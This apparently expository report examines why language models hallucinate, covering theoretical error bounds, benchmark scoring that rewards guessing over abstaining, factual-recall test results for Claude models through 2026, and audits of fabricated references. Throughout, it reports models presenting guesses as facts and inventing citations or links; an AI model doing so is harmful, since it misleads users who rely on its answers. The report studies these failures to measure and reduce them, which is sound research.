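This also holds with at least 99% probability. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion training examples, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each, so a calibrated model would get at least 19% of birthday questions wrong. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to under 8%. Capitals of countries appear many times each, so their singleton rate is zero and the bound sets no minimum error rate. This fits the fact that models rarely get them wrong.

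### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors largely to how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while answering "I don't know" scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

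OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher by accuracy, but deducting a point for each wrong answer would give it −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question itself. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or three points. A model that is 80% confident can then expect 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points from answering. At 70% confidence it can expect −0.2 points and should abstain, and at exactly 75% it breaks even.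 (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as two points, which would put the break-even confidence at 67%.)

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version in *Nature*, corrects the number and adds an experiment with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed and abstained if they didn't. For Claude, this precaution lowered accuracy from 37% to 34% but raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.14 when a wrong answer lost one point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the precaution improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

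Stating the scoring did not by itself stop Claude from answering too often. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points per error, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can count against a useful fix, but not that any developer rejected one for that reason. Anthropic had already started to use another kind of score. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, includes a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 50%. If the "absolutely certain" rule in the same model's system prompt is read as a confidence target, the threshold would be 100% and the penalty for a wrong answer would be infinite. However, a caution can reasonably have a higher threshold than an abstention because it burdens the user less.

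### How much repetition a model needs

The theorems don't cover how well a network remembers the rare facts it did see. To measure this, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention the entities in both a quiz question and its answer. They compared these counts with accuracy on several sets of questions, for models of various sizes, including one with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Accuracy rose strongly with the number of documents, and they found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models remembered more rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data. Giving the model retrieved documents made it less dependent on what it had seen in training.

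*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a test built from facts in Wikidata, a public database, instead of from training data. Each question has a popularity score. The study also tested whether a system could decide for each question whether to retrieve text or rely on memory. Anthropic's obscure-fact rule required a similar decision, but in 2024 Claude could only warn the user.

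These results are several years old, but the pattern has lasted. *PretrainRL* (2026) reports that commercial models still do poorly on PopQA. It also compares three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on factual questions, where accuracy was 13% with 4 billion parameters, 16% with 8 billion and 19% with 14 billion. A training method designed to strengthen factual memory raised the largest model to 63%, so poor recall of rare facts is partly a result of how models are trained. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives a single formula that predicts recall from model size and topic frequency.

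*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a rare fact produces only a few noisy adjustments to a model's weights, while common patterns produce many consistent ones. When the trace of the rare fact is too weak, the model falls back on whatever is common in similar contexts. This mechanism is likely gradual, and the survey's account gives no reason to think that a model becomes reliable on a fact once it has appeared three times.

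Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first direct test of the Kalai–Vempala bound. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. By changing how often records repeated, they varied the share of singletons from 0% to 100%, and the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% rate is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of singletons.

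They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, with little effect on accuracy. The repetition made the model overconfident about those examples, so it produced them more often and unfamiliar statements less often. In GPT-2, which has a design closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. These experiments support the direction of the theory, but their numbers are a poor guide to a model the size of Claude.

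### Famous works with obscure details

Invented references were already notorious when Kalai and Vempala wrote, but the singleton bound gives no reason to expect many of them, because few references are singletons. They point out that people publish in order to be noticed, and that even a paper nobody cites tends to appear on its author's CV, on university pages and in several indexes. They suggest limited model capacity as a cause. The *Nature* version similarly remarks that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

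Some details of a reference also appear less often than others. People mention a well-known paper by its title or first author, and rarely repeat its volume and page numbers. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, had the OpenAI model GPT-4.1 generate 100 citations in 20 areas of computer science and checked them by hand. The model learned titles and first authors earliest. Journals, conferences and numbers needed far more repetition, and the model had essentially not learned publication years. The model could mix up even highly cited papers if their titles and authors overlapped.

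Niimi also found that accuracy reached a turning point at around 90 citations, and that at around 1,200 the model began to reproduce records almost word for word. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) puts the second threshold at about 1,000 for the same model, under instructions that in effect ruled out "I don't know". Both results come from one model and one field, so the exact numbers may not carry over to Claude, but they are far above "once or twice". A paper with 50 citations appears online dozens of times, so Claude had no reason to treat it as obscure under the 2024 rule, yet a model might well get its details wrong.

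Other tests rank the details somewhat differently. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), each model produced about 12,000 references from memory, across 50 computer science topics and eight citation styles. Authors were the least accurate field for every model. This is compatible with Niimi's result, since it's easier to name the first author than the whole list. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that volume and page numbers are error-prone in all models.

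The chance of an error also grows with each detail in a reference. If a model had a 95% chance of getting the title right, 80% for the authors, 90% for the year and 70% for the pages, and these were independent, it would get the whole reference right about 48% of the time.

A request such as "give me five papers on clockmakers' guilds" also differs from a quiz question such as "Who wrote this paper?" because the model has to come up with the papers itself instead of answering about a particular one. Miao and Kearns measured prompted recall and free generation separately, and note that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A model might therefore recognise every real paper on the guilds and still invent some when asked for a list.

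These findings support having a citation warning separate from the obscure-fact warning and applying it to famous works too, as the Sonnet 3.5 prompt did but the Sonnet 3.7 prompt did not.

### How far the theory applies to Claude

Both bounds apply most directly to base models, which have gone through pretraining but no further training. Claude is not a base model, and Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They give the counterexample of a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Further training can also change calibration. The confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Nobody can therefore calculate Claude's error rate from a singleton rate. The theory does help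 predict which kinds of facts a pretrained model will most often get wrong, and so where later training has the most to correct.

The bounds also don't apply to a model that abstains. A model that says "I don't know" where people would normally write a date imitates text poorly, so it is miscalibrated in the theorems' sense. It can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The result that "calibrated language models must hallucinate" therefore doesn't excuse a chatbot that presents guesses as facts. Adding a warning doesn't avoid the bounds, because an answer with a false date still counts as an error.

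Some errors have nothing to do with rarity. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among those that got it wrong. Models process text in tokens, not letters, which makes counting letters awkward, and a warning about obscure facts would not have helped with that. Claude's prompt at the time told it to count letters step by step, but the researchers had asked for the number alone, which probably kept it from doing so.

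Finally, how often a fact appears on the internet can differ from how often it appears in the training data. Developers filter what they collect and, as Kalai and Vempala note, work hard to remove duplicates. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that the theory deals with what statements mean, whereas the simplest duplicate filters compare their wording. So a death notice that 500 websites copied word for word could reach the model once, while a death that two local historians described in their own words could reach it twice.

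## Tests of factual recall: how often Claude errs and how often it declines

A closed-book test asks a model factual questions without letting it search, so the model has to answer from what it retained in training. Each response is right, wrong or declined, and a score that counts only right answers doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones.

### Anthropic's obscure questions, early 2024

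Anthropic was counting all three outcomes before any of its published prompts included a hallucination warning. Its *Claude 3 Model Card*, the technical report on Opus 3, Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3, describes three sets of questions.

100Q Hard has 100 human-written questions that are fairly obscure and likely to draw doubtful or false answers from the older Claude 2 models. One is about how Berkeley Bowl got its name, and another is about Mary I, Countess of Menteith. Each "Multi-factual" question has several parts, such as when Harvey Mudd College was founded, who paid for it and when classes began. Easy-Medium QA has about 60 simpler questions, such as who created Esperanto and when.

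A response counted as wrong if it contradicted anything in the reference answer. It counted as "unsure" only if the model answered no part of the question, said it lacked the information, and contradicted nothing.

Opus 3 answered 46.5% of the 100Q Hard questions correctly, almost twice the figure for Claude 2.1. On the Multi-factual questions, it answered 62.8% correctly, compared with 43.8% for Claude 2.1, and gave about half as many wrong answers. The model card shows the shares of wrong and unsure answers only as bars in a chart, without exact figures. All the models were nearly perfect on the easy set, which Anthropic used to check that they weren't avoiding errors by declining questions they could answer.

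The improvement on 100Q Hard is probably somewhat exaggerated. Anthropic picked questions that Claude 2 struggled with, so a new model with the same amount of knowledge but different gaps would have scored higher. With only 100 questions, chance alone can also move a score near 50% by about 10 points in either direction.

Anthropic also concedes that wrong information may be acceptable when the model explicitly hedges it, although the scoring gave no credit for hedging. A few months later, the obscure-fact warning required Opus 3 to give hedged answers like these.

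### SimpleQA and the models that had the warnings

SimpleQA, the OpenAI test that Kalai and colleagues later used, appeared in late 2024, while Sonnet 3.5 had both warnings in its prompt. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it. Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that wouldn't change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They discarded a question if all four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, were right. Another trainer then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two trainers' answers agreed. A further check on 1,000 of the 4,326 questions suggested that about 3% were flawed, for example because reputable sources disagreed.

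An automatic grader marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Any response that contradicted the reference answer was marked incorrect, even if the model hedged. So if Sonnet 3.5 had given a false date and then warned that it might hallucinate, the grader would still have marked the response incorrect.

The first three columns of figures below are the published results, in percent of all questions. The last two follow from them.

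| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 79 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 77 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 61 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 56 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 61 | 98 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 53 | 84 |

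Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.5, which both had an obscure-fact warning in their app prompts that year, got more questions wrong than right. They also declined far more often than GPT-4o. OpenAI's models were at some disadvantage because the trainers had selected questions that such models got wrong. But Wei and colleagues took Claude's low scores as a sign that the questions were hard for other companies' models too.

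Most of these facts were not obscure by the "once or twice" standard in Anthropic's prompts. The trainers had to find sources on at least two websites for each question, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326. Since many sites copy Wikipedia, Claude could reasonably have judged that a typical SimpleQA fact appeared online more than twice, and so given no warning. Yet more than half of the answers Sonnet 3.5 gave were wrong. If the warning was meant to cover facts Claude was likely to get wrong, its threshold was too low.

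### Why the error rates rank models differently

Suppose Haiku 3 and Opus 3 each face 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Haiku attempts 247, getting 51 right and 196 wrong. Opus attempts 604, getting 235 right and 369 wrong. Haiku is wrong on 19.6% of all questions and Opus on 36.9%, so Haiku looks nearly twice as reliable. But Haiku is wrong on 79% of the questions it attempts (196/247) and Opus on 61% (369/604), so Opus looks better by that measure.

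The error rate among attempted questions is the relevant one for someone who has just received an answer, since declined questions no longer matter. The rate among all questions is more useful to a company that wants to know how many false statements its product will make. Opus 3 and GPT-4o were equally unreliable when they answered, but GPT-4o made far more false statements because it almost never declined.

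Haiku 3's system prompt had no hallucination warning in July 2024. Anthropic could have argued that Haiku needed one less than Opus did, because it answered a smaller share of all questions incorrectly. But a larger share of the answers Haiku did give were wrong, so its users had more reason to check them.

The last column of the table shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Sonnet 3.5 knew more than Opus 3 and gave fewer wrong answers by both of the other measures, but it did slightly worse on this one (51% against 48%), so it was no more inclined to decline when it didn't know.

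### How each score penalises a wrong answer

Wei and colleagues summarise SimpleQA results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: right answers as a share of all questions, and right answers as a share of attempts. If $C$ is the share of questions answered correctly and $A$ the share attempted, this works out as

$$F = \frac{2C}{1 + A}$$

A wrong answer therefore lowers the score slightly, because it raises $A$ without raising $C$. A guess improves the score if its chance of being right is above $F/2$. Sonnet 3.5 had an F-score of 35%, so it would have gained by guessing whenever it had at least an 18% chance of being right. The researchers acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of one point, every model in the table scores below zero. Sonnet 3.5 gets 28.9 − 36.1, or about −7 per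 hundred questions, and GPT-4o gets about −23.

AA-Omniscience, a newer test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses this one-point penalty. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources in six fields, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Declining earns nothing (Artificial Analysis, 2025), and total scores range from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score zero. In November 2025, only three of the models tested scored higher than that, led by Claude Opus 4.1 with 4.8.

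The company also publishes a "hallucination rate" (the last column of the table above), which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right. A rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the model's answers are false, and a model that knows very little can have a very low rate by declining nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, in one 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination.

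### Claude's results in 2026

Anthropic now runs AA-Omniscience itself and reports the results in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a net score of 0.49, or 49 on the hundred-point scale. Anthropic used only the public questions, of which there were 600 when Artificial Analysis launched the test. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than that of Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, but its rate of wrong answers was also 6% higher, and it declined to answer less often than earlier Opus models.

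If these differences are percentage points, Opus 5 declined about 17 fewer questions in every hundred than Opus 4.8, and gave 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, Opus 5 scores 5 points higher. If each wrong answer loses three points, which corresponds to answering only when at least 75% sure, it scores 7 points lower. So whether Opus 5 is an improvement here depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

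Other Claude models released in 2026 changed in similar ways. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, part of its most capable line of models, declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that Sonnet 5.5 also gave more right answers and slightly more wrong ones than Sonnet 5. Its net score rose but remained below those of the other Claude models in the comparison. The Hub's summary for Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has no figures for factual recall.

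The Hub also states that Mythos 5.1 "hallucinates less" than earlier models. That finding comes from simulated conversations and tasks, where hallucination includes inventing the contents of a file or an earlier message. A model can improve on those tests and still guess more often about obscure facts.

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has the best result so far. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives it an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest effort setting. The difference between the two figures implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, so it declined or only partly answered about 9%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two still share one underlying model, so Mythos 5.2 should know about as much.

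Version 1.1 dates from October 2026 and omits questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5 answered 65% of questions correctly on the older version and had a net score of 43, which implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly. Fable 5.2 therefore gave roughly half as many wrong answers on a harder set of questions.

### More knowledge, but no clear gain in declining

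The closest comparison between models with and without the warnings uses SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues tested Opus 4.5, which had neither warning in its app prompt. It got 37% of the questions right and scored 0.07 with one point deducted for each wrong answer, so it must have been wrong on about 30% and declined about 33%.

The table lists this result alongside later ones. The shares of wrong and declined responses come from subtracting published figures, so they may be off by about a point. On AA-Omniscience, "declined" also includes partial answers.

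| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA | 37 | 30 | 33 | 45 | 48 |
| Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60 | 27 | 13 | 31 | 68 |
| Opus 5 | AA-Omniscience v1 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 28 | 62 |
| Fable 5 | AA-Omniscience v1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 25 | 63 |
| Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 57 |

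Opus 3 answered 23.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 37% wrongly, while Opus 4.5 answered 37% correctly and 30% wrongly. But when they didn't have the right answer, both models gave a wrong one about 48% of the time instead of declining. So Opus 4.5 erred less because it knew more, not because it had become better at declining. The two research teams may have used different prompts and settings, so a difference of a few points is meaningless, but a large improvement in declining would probably have been visible.

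Other figures for Opus 4.5 agree with this. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the OpenAI test to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates and wrong reference answers and balancing the topics. Opus 4.5 had a net score of 8% on that version and 16% on AA-Omniscience, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the model's system card. The commentary criticises the model for being too willing to give a wrong answer when it should decline.

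Almost half of the answers that Opus 4.5 gave on SimpleQA were wrong, so these results don't support the idea that Anthropic could drop the warning about obscure facts because Claude had stopped getting them wrong. A new model may well have passed Anthropic's own tests without the instruction, as the previous sections suggested, but passing can't have required it to be reliable on questions this hard.

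By late 2026 the case is stronger. On questions chosen for their difficulty, only about 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gave were wrong. But when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. As a model's knowledge grows, its errors become rarer, and users have less reason to expect one.

Scores from different years are hard to compare even when the test keeps its name. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.6 got 41% of 100Q-Hard right. Opus 3 got 46.5% in 2024. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have less factual knowledge than a model two years older. Anthropic may have replaced some questions or graded them more strictly, or Opus 4.6 may have declined questions that Opus 3 guessed at.

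On the same version of the test, Anthropic gave Opus 5 a net score of 49 and Artificial Analysis gave it 37. The prompt, the effort setting or the grading probably differed. Anthropic used the public questions, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because Artificial Analysis found nearly identical scores on public and private questions across 86 models when it launched version 1.1.

### From test scores to ordinary use

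These percentages don't measure how often Claude misinforms people in everyday conversations. The test builders looked for questions that models get wrong, and later removed those that had become easy. Difficulty greatly affects the results, as Opus 3 was nearly perfect on Anthropic's 60 easy questions but wrong on 37% of SimpleQA. A typical user asks both easy and hard questions, and no test described here measures that mixture. As of late 2026, Claude can also search in many chats, which closed-book tests don't allow.

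Ordinary use can also be harder than a test because most of these questions ask for one short fact, while users often ask for an explanation or a biography with dozens. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions alone and as parts of longer requests, using 600 queries in all. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on where a fact came in the answer, and a run of wrong answers made another wrong one more likely. A low error rate on short questions therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in long answers, or in reference lists, where every entry has several details to get right.

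Most of these runs were also done without the Claude apps' system prompt, which can change results considerably. On a test of political even-handedness in the Transparency Hub, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other viewpoints in 41.4% of its answers through the API and in 60.2% with the app's prompt, which asks for that behaviour. The current rule that Claude should say when it is "not certain" might similarly lead it to decline or hedge more often in the apps. If it only hedged, SimpleQA would grade its answers the same way.

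## Audits of AI-written references, with and without web search

References are easier to check than most facts. An auditor asks a model for references, looks each one up in bibliographic databases, and counts the ones that don't match any listed work. The result depends heavily on what the auditor asks for and how close a match has to be, and published rates of unmatched references for Claude range from about 10% to 64%.

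### The early audits

By the time Anthropic wrote the citation warning in mid-2024, researchers had documented invented references in other companies' models. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. They searched databases and websites for the 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. According to *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's contained mistakes. So about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and correct.

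In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, a harder task. The chatbots had to find the same studies that human researchers had found for systematic reviews, which try to collect all the evidence on a medical question. A model can't do this by naming a few famous works, though it can when someone asks for general reading. Bard invented 91.4% of its references.

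Neither audit included Claude, so the warning may be based as much on common knowledge about language models as on any count of Claude's own references.

### Claude's references from memory

In *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval*, Cabezas-Clavijo and Sidorenko-Bautista (2025) audited the free versions of eight chatbots, including the Claude app. They ran the tests on February 7–9, 2025, when Claude's published prompt included the citation warning. Posing as a student with a final project, they asked each chatbot for ten references in each of five subjects (cardiology, mechanical engineering, organic chemistry, sociology and art history), then searched for all 400 references by hand.

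Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 50 references, and 64% were "wrong or fabricated". The researchers counted real works with smaller mistakes separately, so most of that 64% were probably invented. With only 50 references, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 76% by chance alone. The researchers did not score any caveats Claude attached to the references.

Claude did badly partly because of the kinds of sources it cited. Two thirds of its references were to journal articles, and their average age was about three years. Grok and DeepSeek, which fabricated no references, mostly listed books, many of them standard textbooks. Across all eight chatbots, 78% of the article references were wrong or fabricated, compared with 13% of the book references.

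Later audits are much larger, but they use the API, so the app's warnings don't apply. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references that ten models produced on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and looked for each one in three databases. A reference counted as real if it scored at least 80 out of 100 for similarity to a listed work. The title made up 60% of the score, and the authors and year 20% each.

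By this standard, 48.8% of Claude Haiku 3.5's references were hallucinated and 56.8% of Haiku 4.5's, the highest rate of the ten. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, the rates fell to 19.2% and 22.8%. These lower figures are probably closer to the share of references that were entirely made up. Another model with web search checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and found 71 of the works. Most of the references counted as hallucinated under the stricter threshold therefore seem to be real papers with garbled details.

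Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that was confident of only five had to break one of these instructions. The prompt in *GhostCite* was stricter, requiring exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and forbidding apologies. *GhostCite* tested 13 models in 40 fields of computer science. Of the 28,800 references from Claude Sonnet 4, 21.8% had a title that matched no known work. This was the third-lowest rate, and GPT-5's was 50.9%. The check covered only titles, so a reference with a real title but the wrong authors passed.

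Both prompts made it hard for a model to admit that it had run out of papers it knew. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, counted refusals separately. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it from memory. They searched for every title in four indexes and sorted the 24,518 responses into four groups:

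- verifiable, meaning a real paper with an identifier that led to it
- partial match, meaning a real paper with no working identifier
- fabricated
- declined

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a verifiable reference in 76.6% of its responses, and Opus 4.6 did so in 77.6%. Sonnet 4.5 fabricated a reference in 13.0% of responses. Opus 4.6's fabrication rate must lie between 13% and 22%, because no model that seldom declined fabricated less often than Sonnet 4.5.

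Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 were nearly equal at finding a real paper, but Opus 4.6 was much more accurate on the details. It listed the authors correctly in 78.7% of its verifiable references, compared with 28.7% for Sonnet 4.5. Models typically got the first author right and made up the coauthors. Every field was correct in 54.6% of Opus 4.6's responses, the best result of the 26 models, and in 19.9% of Sonnet 4.5's. With either model, a user could find the paper by looking up its title and copy the correct authors from there.

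Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the time. Asked for 1,000 references, it would decline 521 times, invent 102 and name about 377 real papers. Sonnet 4.5 would invent 130 but name at least 840 real ones. When Opus 4.8 did answer, it invented 21.3% of the references, a higher share than Sonnet 4.5 did.

Opus 4.8 responded that it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic information. Anthropic had instructed Sonnet 3.7 to do something similar for niche topics, but Opus 4.8 did it without the app's prompt, so the behaviour most likely came from training. Of the other models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more than rarely, in 14.9% of its responses.

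The task was also unusually hard because in 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabrication that had appeared in print, so no real paper may have fit.

Many smaller audits don't test Claude. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* checked 300 references on neurocritical care from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4. Of these, 28.3% didn't exist and 55.0% had some inaccuracy, so the reported rate nearly doubles if any inaccuracy counts as a hallucination. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used orthopaedic guidelines and found that the model invented 7.1% of 2,736 references, but fewer than half were entirely correct.

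### Was "niche topic" a sensible trigger?

In February 2025, Anthropic replaced the warning on every citation with a rule against naming works on niche topics. The change makes sense if models invent more references on such topics, and in general they do. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* tests this most directly, though only on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers asked the model for literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders that differ in how well the public knows them. According to Naser, it invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28–29% on the two less familiar ones.

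Differences between academic fields support the same conclusion. Across Naser's ten models, the strict hallucination rate averaged 26.6% in AI, which is widely covered online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, whose papers appear mainly in subscription journals. In *GhostCite*, the average rate ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries.

In digital libraries, 97.2% of Claude's references were invalid, more than four times its overall average. That field, one of 40, accounted for about a ninth of all its invalid references. Few people would call digital libraries obscure, so the niche-topic rule probably wouldn't have applied. The researchers' prompt also named a representative paper for each field, and their choice of paper may explain some of the difference between fields.

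The cardiology request is a clearer counterexample. "Ten relevant references in cardiology" is about as broad as an academic request can be, yet half of the eight chatbots' references in health sciences were wrong or fabricated. The individual papers may still have been obscure even though the topic was famous. Niimi's results on citation counts suggested that accuracy depends mainly on how well known the particular work is, and Claude tended to cite recent articles.

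Recency is a separate risk. In *GhostCite*, 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Models can't remember papers from after their training, but they also seem to prefer recent dates when they invent references, so the figures don't measure memory alone. Naser asked for "seminal" papers in some prompts and recent ones in others, and all ten models did worse on the recent ones. The Sonnet 3.7 prompt included recent research in its obscure-fact warning, but its citation rule mentioned only niche topics.

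The number of references requested seems to matter less. *GhostCite* reports no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30. But all three are fairly long lists, and a request for the single best-known paper might well go better.

How strictly the user demands references may matter more. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems, none of them Claude. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid references. Without strict requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims without citing anything.

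Naser goes further and concludes that requests for references cause the fabrication, because no model produced a formal reference in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any. But those prompts also told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result mostly shows that the models followed instructions.

Repetition is a much better indicator than topic of whether a reference is real. Naser ran each prompt three times. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar pattern in *GhostCite*, where about 57% of its valid references repeated a title it had already given in another run, compared with 18% of its invalid ones. A user can apply this test by asking again in a new chat. Anthropic couldn't easily have written it into a system prompt, because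 Claude sees only the current conversation.

So the niche-topic rule was aimed at a real difference, but it left out recent work and lesser-known papers on mainstream subjects.

### How a citation made with search differs

Suppose a user asks Claude, which can search the web, how a clockmakers' guild raised money. Claude writes a query, and the search tool returns a list of pages with their addresses and some of their text. One passage states that most members paid a fee on admission. Claude quotes the passage or, more often, paraphrases it, then attaches a link to its sentence.

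Each step can fail differently. The tool may return a page about another guild. Claude may change "most members" to "all members" when paraphrasing, or attach the link to the next sentence, which the page doesn't support. It may also write an address from memory instead of copying one from the results, which is the only one of these errors likely to produce an invented source.

When search works, it therefore removes the main cause of fabricated citations, but a model can still produce unsupported ones in several ways. The search tool also has to be properly connected. In *GhostCite*, turning on online search changed Claude Sonnet 4's rate only from 21.4% to 22.3%. The researchers used a switch in a third-party service and caution that it may not have activated Anthropic's own search tool, so the result is weak evidence about search in the Claude apps.

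### Dead and invented links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to distinguish invented links from links to pages that have since disappeared. It counts a link as hallucinated if the link doesn't work and the archive has no copy from any date. This is good evidence but not proof, because the archive never saved some real pages.

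| Model with search | Links | Not working | Not working and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The two Claude models had the lowest rates of invented links among the ten systems in this comparison. Most of their broken links led to pages that had once existed, which would fit Claude having copied them from slightly outdated search results. None of the GPT-4o model's broken links had an archived copy, so it may have been making up some addresses.

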